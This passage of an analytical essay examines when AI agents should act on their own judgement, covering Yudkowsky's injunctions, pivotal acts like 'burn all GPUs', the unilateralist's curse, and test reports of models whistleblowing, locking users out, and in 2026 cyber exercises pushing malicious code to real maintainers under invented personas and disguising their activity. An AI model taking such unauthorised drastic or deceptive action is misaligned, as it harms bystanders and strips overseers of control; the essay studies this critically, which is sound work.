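*Ethical Injunctions* (2008), published a few days later, extends the idea. It argues that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. Yudkowsky adds that redoing the calculation to allow for your own corruption would not help, because the same suspect mind would be doing it. He imagines a half-built AI whose programmers are still adjusting its goals. If it ever concludes that it should deceive them, it should shut itself down at once without reconsidering, because an AI with damaged goals would probably decide to keep running.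 He admitted that he did not yet know how to build this safeguard.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples is awkward for him. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and other Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry due to carry heavy water for Germany's atomic programme. A watchman found them and agreed to keep quiet, but they did not warn him. They sank the ferry, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky says he "can't say a word against it", although he thinks Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway. Yet the saboteurs risked the life of an innocent man who had helped them, for a benefit that by Yudkowsky's own estimate probably did not exist. He ends the post unsure whether he can endorse an injunction that holds in every possible situation.

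### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers discuss a similar problem as one of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you are reasoning rather than about the subject itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the example of Aisha, who is flying a small plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, which the evidence makes 99 per cent likely. Then she notices that she is high enough to be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

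The gauges have not changed, but it would be reckless for Aisha to fly on. She can't argue that her mind must be fine because her sums show plenty of fuel, since she would be relying on the very reasoning that is in doubt. Many philosophers conclude that she must set the calculation aside and ask how reliable someone in her condition would be. The grid system would make the same mistake if it used its own forecast to dismiss the operator who suspects a faulty sensor.

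Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that even a perfect reasoner should respond to such evidence. If it has good but misleading grounds to think that a drug has distorted its reasoning, it should lose confidence in a conclusion that was sound. He also notes that this evidence affects people differently. Aisha's altitude gives no reason for doubt to someone reading the same gauges on the ground, so she would do well to radio them. Operators can likewise check a grid system's forecast if they understand how the system reached it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI reaches its conclusions and so can't be certain that they are correct.

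Some philosophers deny that Aisha should change her mind about the fuel. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if doubt about your own reasoning can override any rule for forming beliefs, it can also override the rule that tells you when to doubt. To avoid an endless series of rules, you have to stop at one that doubt cannot override, and you might as well stop at the ordinary rule of believing what the gauges support. This is a serious problem for a general theory of rational belief, but it matters less for deciding how a pilot should behave. Smithies observes in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence* that a pilot who routinely ignores signs of oxygen shortage endangers his life even when his calculations are right. An airline can therefore forbid the habit without settling what Aisha ought to believe.

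It is unclear how far this supports a rule against wrongful acts. The evidence lowers Aisha's confidence from 99 per cent to about 50, which is enough to call off an ocean crossing. But, as with the grid system, self-doubt alone would stop the agent in the break-even sum only if fewer than one in 500 conclusions of the form "I must do this terrible thing to prevent a disaster" were right. Nobody has reliable figures for people, and researchers have only begun to test how AI systems judge in such situations.

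The better argument is that a faulty reasoner also makes every other estimate in the calculation, including how many people will die, whether the act will work and what else it could try. At that altitude, Aisha can't rely on her estimate of the distance to the nearest airfield either.

### Doubt about doing nothing

An agent that may be wrong about the catastrophe may also be wrong that holding back is safe. If there is a 1 per cent chance that acting causes some unforeseen disaster, there might be an equal chance that not acting does, in which case the two cancel out. If the missiles had been real, Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false could have used up the few minutes his leaders had to respond.

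This objection defeats any argument from general modesty, but it is weaker against an argument from specific warning signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Katia Vavova and Christensen distinguish two principles. Under the first, you must revise a belief whenever you lack independent grounds for trusting yourself, which would leave you doubting almost everything. Under the second, you must revise it only when you have independent grounds for thinking you are mistaken. The second seems more sensible. An agent that concludes it must kill people has such grounds if faults and deception produce that conclusion much more often than real emergencies do. It has no comparable reason to distrust the conclusion that it should ring the duty manager.

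Restraint also tends to leave the decision with other people, who will not make all the same mistakes as the agent. (Doubt about its own judgement may also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.) Much of that advantage disappears when nobody else will act and waiting is as irreversible as acting, which is nearly true in the grid case.

### Reasoners that make fewer mistakes

Yudkowsky limits the rule to humans, as the words "Among Humans" in his title indicate. He would not recommend it to a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates, meaning events they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. He thinks humans evolved a tendency to be corrupted by power, and that a well-designed AI would not develop it. If such an AI judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five, he would not take that as a sign of malfunction. He adds that a single AI living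 among humans would also have to consider other things, such as what people learn from its example.

He is right that a more reliable reasoner needs such a rule less. But he was writing about an AI whose designers had succeeded, and his shutdown rule was for an unfinished one. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so a system could pick up the human habit of making excuses. It could also have faults that no human has.

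Designers would also have to know that the system was reliable enough. With the illustrative figures above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million before an alarm was about 90 per cent likely to be genuine. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would need about three million nights in a row without a false alarm, which is more than 8,000 years. They could simulate the nights instead, but the simulation would contain only problems that somebody had thought of. Even anticipating a problem might not be enough, since the satellite's designers had chosen its viewing angle to deal with sunlight and sunlight still caused the false alarm.

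### Which way Petrov's judgement pointed

Petrov seems to be a counterexample to this advice about rules, since he trusted his own judgement over a computer he was under orders to follow. He believed his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. An officer who followed the readouts without question would have told his superiors that a nuclear war had begun.

But Petrov's judgement favoured restraint. The orders he departed from called for a step towards a nuclear launch. Yudkowsky's injunctions would never have required that step, because they only forbid terrible acts. An officer who saw blank screens, had a gut feeling that missiles were coming, and was able to fire could trust himself as much as Petrov did, but hardly anyone would want him on duty. So Petrov's example supports letting an agent question an alarm or decline to act on it, but not letting it do something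 terrible because it has convinced itself that catastrophe is coming.

Petrov's decision is also a single case, and he is famous because he turned out to be right. He himself put the odds at about 50-50. But he told headquarters what he thought, and if he had been wrong, the radar crews would have had a chance to correct him a few minutes later. A grid system that dismissed its own blackout forecast as a fault and told nobody would also be trusting its own judgement in favour of restraint, but if the forecast was right, the operators would only find out when the power failed.

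## The proposal that one AI should stop all dangerous AI

The grid system from the opening example would wrong 20 people to save a region. Some AI researchers have considered a far larger wrong, which they call a pivotal act: using one powerful AI to take a single decisive step that stops everyone else on Earth from building an AI that humans can't control. In the usual version, the developers unilaterally choose the act and their AI carries it out. They would not have permission from the companies, governments and private owners whose computers the AI disabled.

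### Why some thought it necessary

The best-known case for a pivotal act is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky argues that an AI much more capable than people will kill everyone unless its developers have aligned it, which means making it reliably do what they intend. He says they must succeed on the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure.

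Even if one careful group builds a powerful AI, Yudkowsky expects that within two years five other groups will be able to destroy the world, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If all the powerful companies held back, weaker ones would eventually gain that ability. Building a weak, harmless AI wouldn't help, because it couldn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the careful group must use its AI while few others have one, to do something big enough to stop the rest.

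His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it because it would take slightly more power than he thinks the real act would need, and he expects the realistic options to stay too shocking for public discussion. He also denies that any gentler version exists, because he thinks an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop everyone else.

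Burning the chips would destroy the property of millions of innocent people, and some patients would presumably die when hospital computers failed. If the alternative really is the death of everyone, a consequentialist and a threshold deontologist would both approve. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept even an AI that performed the task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

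A pivotal act only makes sense if everyone will otherwise almost certainly die and nothing else offers better odds. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that powerful AI could well disempower humanity, but disputes both of these conditions. He thinks that persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. Someone who prefers the pivotal act must therefore be extremely confident about how politics will go. As in the false-alarm calculations, a pivotal act has to be better than both inaction and the best alternative.

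Christiano also thinks that no single act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an uncontrolled AI would need to grow. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that no single weak act is enough, because several weak acts might be enough together. Neither man can prove his technological forecast about whether they would be enough in time.

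### Critch's objections

Even if a pivotal act would be right when the time came, planning one has effects long before then. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on these effects, asking what happens to a laboratory that intends to destroy everyone else's chips and to the laboratories around it.

The rivals fear that the first laboratory will destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to prepare a pivotal act of their own. Each then has less time to make its AI safe, which is the danger the plan was supposed to remove. Governments would have even more reason for alarm. Christiano points out that the power to confiscate the world's computers is also the power to dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. A state that learned of the plan might well attack the laboratory before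 its AI was ready.

Critch's other objection is that the laboratory needs staff who are willing to break into other companies' systems and ignore national borders for the greater good. He imagines the chief executive wondering whether one of them will come to a different view of the greater good, slip out with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 that people who seize power for the good of the tribe tend to misuse it, and his warning applies to these employees too.

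Keeping the plan secret, as a defender might suggest, would avoid alarming the rivals, but it would make the staff problem worse because no outsider could check what the staff were doing. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world secretly.

Critch still wants dangerous AI to be stopped, but he agrees that no weak pivotal act exists and concludes that no single institution should attempt a strong one. He proposes instead a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change, so that no one party looks as if it is about to transform the world. For example, he imagines an "immune system" for the internet. Some parties make networks much more secure, while others design, build and install devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.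 Critch argues that attempting such a process is safer and more practical, but he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the example sounded gentle because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary." Another commenter suspected that a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile. The commenter asked how often it would fire on a false alarm and what would happen if the suspect computer was in China or Russia.

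These questions show that dividing up a coercive plan doesn't make it voluntary. But they don't address what Critch said about fear and staffing. When parliaments debate each piece in public, rivals have less reason to race, and if the first few emitters misfire, people can stop before they build the rest.

### From a pivotal act to an agreed halt

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now campaigns for the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, an approach much closer to a shared process. MIRI (2024) explains that it switched to this strategy in 2023, partly because policymakers had begun to discuss the danger seriously. The website for the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

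MIRI's governance team published its own draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the articles. The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The main limits are:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that number. Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
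- **Chips.** Owners of more than 16 leading AI chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, must move them into monitored facilities.
- **Research.** Signatories restrict work on more efficient chips and training methods, because these would let a smaller group build a dangerous AI.

If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the agreement also allows signatories to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They must limit harm to others, explain their actions publicly and stop once the project stops. An executive council then reviews whether any attack was necessary and proportionate.

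MIRI now offers answers to most of the questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch. The aim has hardly changed since 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that restraint would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. The proposed agreement is meant to stop both. The main difference is that governments would decide, acting under published rules. Inspectors could check the evidence, and a signatory could leave after a year's notice. An attack on a country that never signed would still lack that country's consent, and the ministers who ordered it might well have dirty hands.

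The weak point is getting governments to sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in the published version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the political will doesn't exist yet. They believe the measures would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them today, but that technical progress could make them less effective. MIRI answers the objection that some countries would stay out by arguing that a coalition controlling the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter a holdout.

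### How the most optimistic agent decides

Critch pictures several laboratories, each ready to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a mathematical problem with such situations. When several well-meaning agents can each take a step alone, the one who thinks best of the step decides for everyone, so harmful steps happen too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse and gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits there, and hardly anyone had. Then a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants overran large areas of farmland.

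In their model an act has a true value *V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of *N* agents estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 5 per cent, the results are:

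| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The agents in this model are unselfish and have no bias towards action. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate, which is the one that leads to action, rises further above the truth. Good acts don't have the same problem, because it hardly matters if a few agents wrongly hold back.

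The curse is worst for acts whose value is hard to judge. If agents' errors follow a bell curve, each agent has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an act whose true value is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. If the value is three standard deviations below zero, that chance falls to about 1 in 740, and even among 100 agents there is only a 13 per cent chance that anyone makes the mistake. Almost no one would think that poisoning a reservoir serves the common good. But it is very hard to judge whether to disable the world's computers because of an unprecedented danger, so estimates will vary widely.

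A race between laboratories increases this risk. If fear of the others raised each laboratory's chance of mistaking a disastrous pivotal act for a good one from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten would attempt it would rise from 40 to 65 per cent.

The same arithmetic also supports Yudkowsky's starting point. If ten laboratories could each build a superhuman AI, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking its own design safe, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would build a deadly AI. Yudkowsky wants someone to act before that many laboratories can build one. If only one laboratory acted, the risk of it misjudging its pivotal act would be 5 per cent, but its rivals may have made the same plan.

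### Copies of one AI

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the agents' errors are independent. That is a fair approximation for scientists in different countries, but a poor one for copies of the same AI, which share the same flaws because they share the same training.

Suppose 100 copies make exactly the same errors. The chance that at least one takes the harmful act is then only 5 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent for independent agents. But whenever one copy acts, all 100 do, so the average number of mistaken acts is five in both cases. If a single act does all the damage, as a pivotal act would, identical copies are much safer. If the copies instead run power grids in 100 cities, the average number of hospitals cut off is the same in both cases, but identical copies make their mistakes on the same night, when no city has ambulances or generators to lend another.

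Real copies would differ a little, because each one sees different data. Suppose that a shared flaw misleads all of them in 4 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases each copy independently makes a mistake about 1 per cent of the time. Each copy is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 of these moderately similar copies, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one acts and still a 4 per cent chance that they all do.

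Copies are also poor at checking one another. If ten independent agents each wrongly approve a harmful act 5 per cent of the time, and the act needs at least six approvals, it goes ahead less than three times in a million. With ten identical copies it goes ahead 5 per cent of the time, because the vote counts one opinion ten times. A commenter on LessWrong describes a similar problem among people, in which 90 per cent of a population take their view from the same guru. Agreeing with the guru looks like respecting the majority, and the other 10 per cent look like mavericks even though they reached the opposite view independently. A designer who wants a second opinion on a drastic step should ask a person, or at least an AI with different training.

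### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Agents who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. In the example above, ten agents would each have to cut their chance of wrongly acting from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent to bring the group's risk back to 5 per cent. The paper describes three ways to do this.

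The simplest approach is for the agents to share their evidence and discuss it. This takes time, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to publish a method for making a virus more infectious.

Agents who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. A sensible bidder at an auction bids lower because the winner is usually someone who overestimated the prize. In the same way, an agent about to act alone should estimate the act's value given that everyone else has held back. Suppose that good and harmful acts are equally common and that each agent judges 95 per cent of them correctly. An agent who judges an act good should be 95 per cent confident that it is. If one equally reliable agent has examined the act independently and declined, that confidence should fall to 50 per cent, and if two have, to 5 per cent. The others' inaction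 is much weaker evidence if they never considered the act.

The third way to lift the curse is to change conduct but not beliefs, or to "comply in action, defy in thought." An agent may still think the act is right but leaves the decision to a law, a vote or an agreed person. Even a rule that the tallest agent decides would work. American microbiologists used a more sensible method in 1974, when they paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA so that they could discuss the risks together. They kept to the pause until a conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. A corrigible AI would fit this model because it could tell its operators they were wrong and still leave the decision to them.

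Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out everyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never developed the means. For a pivotal act, the voters would be the few companies that had chosen to build extremely powerful AI, and not the billions of other people who would have to live with the result.

### Dissenters who were right, and everyone waiting

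One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues who could have leaked the study presumably thought it wrong to do so, and a vote among them would have kept it secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds the examples of Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and that another principle against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

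Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that their principle could make things worse in a group that is already too timid. A commenter on the essay gives a better reason to exclude Ellsberg's case. The model assumes everyone aims for the common good, but many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

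None of the people on the essay's list did anything terrible to a bystander. Schindler and Tubman broke unjust laws to rescue people, Semmelweis offered evidence that other doctors could test, and Ellsberg let the public decide what to do about the war. Their examples support refusal, rescue and disclosure more than they support drastic harm. Georg Elser, a carpenter, is a harder case. In November 1939 he planted a bomb in a Munich beer hall to kill Hitler, who left 13 minutes before it went off. It killed eight people, including a waitress. Many Germans now honour Elser, and he was surely right about the danger, but he would not have planted the bomb if he had followed a strict principle of conformity.

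An AI may also lack the pressures that restrain people. Ellsberg, for example, faced a possible 115 years in prison. A machine has no career or family to lose, so any reluctance it has must come from its training. The essay's argument that we already have enough conformity is therefore much weaker for AI systems than for people.

Conformity can also block good acts. If ten agents must all agree before a good act can go ahead, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a harmful one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the veto that each of five countries holds in the UN Security Council. A good act can fail even without a veto if every agent acts only when it thinks most of the others would approve. Each may privately favour the act but underestimate how many others agree, and so wait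 while the disaster happens.

MIRI's proposed agreement could prevent a necessary intervention or permit a needless one. Its executive council decides unanimously, so either the United States or China could block a necessary step. But if any signatory may attack a suspected superintelligence project and answer to the council afterwards, the most alarmed government can decide alone to attack. If each of 20 signatories had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless data centre for such a project and attacking it, the chance of at least one needless attack would be 64 per cent. Requiring the council's approval beforehand would reduce that risk, but it would let either government veto action in an emergency.

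The agreement has a better procedure for a smaller decision. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can act alone to change the limits on training, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This allows a quick response, and a mistaken change usually delays someone's research by a month.

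## AI agents that acted on their own judgement in tests, 2025 and 2026

A pivotal act is still only a proposal, but since 2025 researchers have seen AI agents take smaller drastic steps that nobody had authorised. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send emails, run commands and edit files. In one set of tests, a model acted against people it judged to be wrongdoers, and in another, models attacked innocent strangers to finish an exercise.

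### Claude Opus 4 and the falsified drug trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on its tests of the model. In some tests, the model worked at a fictional company whose staff were doing something seriously wrong. The testers gave it tools such as email and a command line, and standing instructions to "act boldly" or "take initiative". Under those conditions, it often sent evidence to journalists and law enforcement or locked users out of systems it could reach. In the best-known example, a drug company was falsifying safety data from a clinical trial, and the model emailed the American drug regulator without asking anyone.

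Anthropic said that earlier models had done similar things less readily, and that such reporting might be appropriate in principle. But it did not present the behaviour as a feature. A model with incomplete or misleading information could accuse the wrong people, so the company advised customers to be careful with instructions of this kind.

Most people heard about the finding from a social media post by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The post left out most of the test conditions, and many readers concluded that Claude might report them to the police. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behaviour a betrayal of trust. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests that gave Claude unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

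Emailing a regulator is whistleblowing, which leaves the decision with people. Locking users out is much closer to the grid system cutting off the hospital, because the model imposes the outcome itself and blocks the people who could correct it.

Later experiments tested what leads models to report misconduct. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged misconduct in a range of simulated workplaces and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Nudging a model to act morally raised the rate substantially. Making its task more complex lowered the rate, as did providing extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the model more obvious alternatives to contacting an outsider.

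*Petri* (2025), by Fronsdal and colleagues, introduced a tool that uses one AI to run test scenarios on another. In some scenarios, a company's supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. More worryingly, some models tried to report these companies too. They may have been following a familiar story about a secretive firm and a discovered memo, without checking whether anyone would be hurt.

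Anthropic has since asked Claude, in its constitution, to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as basically ruled out for now, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough.

### How a small error rate produces many false accusations

Serious wrongdoing is rare, which by Bayes' rule makes a machine's report of it less likely to be true, just as the rarity of missile attacks did for the Soviet missile alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI agents handle ten million work sessions a day and that one in 10,000, or 1,000 sessions, involves a serious crime. Suppose also that the agents report 90 per cent of the guilty sessions and wrongly report one innocent session in 1,000. Every day they would send 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so about 92 per cent of the people they accused would be innocent.

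The American securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year. The agents would file more reports than that in three days. Even if they wrongly reported only a tenth as many innocent sessions, they would still file about 1,000 false reports a day, slightly more than the number of sound ones.

Human whistleblowers also make mistakes, but they usually know their workplace well and risk their careers by speaking up, which discourages careless accusations. An agent may know a company only from a folder of documents. Someone who wanted to harm a rival firm could plant forged documents for that firm's agent to find.

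If reviewers inside each company first checked the reports, dismissing 99 per cent of the false ones and passing on 90 per cent of the sound ones, regulators would receive 810 sound reports and about 100 false ones. This means 89 per cent of the accusations that reached them would be justified. That is a strong argument for sending machine reports through an internal office, but if criminals run the company, they may also control the office.

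### A proposal for authorised channels

Marija Slavkovik and three colleagues try to deal with both problems in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, which they presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. They think agents sometimes have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them, partly because users often cannot see what a product does with their data. Studies of website consent banners found that some sites collected data after visitors had refused. A reporting mechanism in the banner software could alert the producer and, if nothing changed, an auditor and eventually the regulator.

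But they reject "random snitching", meaning an agent's improvised emails to some authority or posts on social media. Their escalation ladder goes from internal compliance to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. An agent starts with internal compliance but may skip it if the matter is urgent. The case moves up if the compliance office fails to act within set limits.

A disclosure counts as protected whistleblowing only if it passes several tests:

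- **Channel and target.** The report breaks a duty of secrecy, goes through an authorised channel and concerns the producer. Reports about users don't qualify and fall under separate rules on confidentiality.
- **Access and content.** The agent had privileged access to the information and makes a serious allegation.
- **Consistency.** The claim is coherent, and reliable evidence such as system logs does not contradict it.

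If a report passes the tests, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restricts who can read the material and opens an investigation. If the agent breaks secrecy through a reporting channel and fails the tests, the institution treats this as an unauthorised disclosure and can impose a sanction.

Claude Opus 4's email about the drug trial would break these rules, because the agent contacted an outside regulator on its own initiative, through ordinary email, without first trying the company's compliance staff. It is less clear whether the drug company would count as the "producer" or the "user", since the paper first uses "producer" for the developer and later for the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. The definition needs settling because most companies that deploy an AI agent rent it from someone else.

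The consistency test is fairly weak. Good forgeries are coherent, and the company's logs might contain nothing that contradicts them, so the investigation would have to catch them. The exception for urgent matters also raises the same difficulty as supreme emergencies. The proposal doesn't say who decides that a case is urgent. If the agent does, an agent that has wrongly concluded people are about to die will probably also conclude that it can skip the compliance office. Even then, it could only go to the auditor or regulator, which is far less risky than letting it lock people out.

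Slavkovik and her colleagues call their scheme a sketch and say much legal and technical work remains. One open question is whether the European Union's law protecting whistleblowers would also cover an engineer who builds a machine to do the reporting.

### The British security tests of July 2026

In a test, Claude Opus 4 reported people whom the scenario described as criminals. A year later, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found AI agents acting against people who had done nothing wrong.

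UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which the institute measured how well seven AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave each model a simulated network and asked it to find a protected piece of data inside. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

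In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who pressed the maintainer to accept the change. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look innocent and kept trying. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

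The models were trying to complete a task, not avert a catastrophe, and no one's life depended on whether they found the data. Unlike Walzer's politician, Mythos 5 had no greater good to weigh against the harm, so we can't learn from the incident how a model would weigh 20 deaths against 2,000. The incident does show how a capable model reasoned when a wrongful act was the easiest remaining way to reach its goal. A system that had to decide about a hospital would need to reason better.

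The institute accepts part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. It had assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone. It had also set up some runs wrongly, putting the intended solution in a part of the network that the instructions made off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

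### What the model wrote about its victims

Before acting, these models write out working notes, called a chain of thought. In its notes, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning characters the testers had created for the exercise. If it had good grounds to believe the people weren't real, the incident would be an honest mistake, like that of the Soviet officers who took an airliner for a surveillance plane.

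Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Long tasks overflow a model's memory, so the software periodically replaces the record of what has happened with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, rewrote its misleading passages in neutral terms and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or stopped and asked it about the situation.

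When given about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even when given all 16 facts.

The researchers next added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 samples, which they rightly call concerning, but without the instruction it had attacked in every sample. The instruction restrained Mythos 5 far better than knowledge of the harm did. With only 25 samples, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

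Mythos 5 was not the only model to do this. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the comparison on seven models, and six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question asked, since only three of the models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

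The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was invented were often very poor. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument and counted how often each appeared in its answers. In 90 per cent of them, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. In 12 per cent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial. In 17 per cent, it argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a legitimate exercise would never authorise an attack on one, thus treating the wrongness of the attack as evidence that it was harmless.

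Every one of these errors favoured going ahead. The researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The longer it worked on the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had found supported this. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning. They hypothesise that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when they relied on convenient false conclusions, but they had no access to the training data.

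In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but it usually didn't during the task.

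The same study found that when Mythos 5 saw signs that its environment was real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not that was true. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had already reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to help a user, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware that it was overstepping.

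Another model in the September study, an unreleased research model, behaved better in at least one run. It spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, and broke into outside accounts, but it stopped when it realised its mistake. When the researchers replayed the run from various points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so stopping may have been luck.

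### Newer models, and tests that they recognise

The institute then built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a clearly stated target, and ran eight models through them. The figures show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down when it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
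| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable version with the same outlook might have delivered one, and OpenAI's two later models attacked more often. Opus 4.8 might also have scored worse with more time, since it ran out of memory in three-quarters of its runs.

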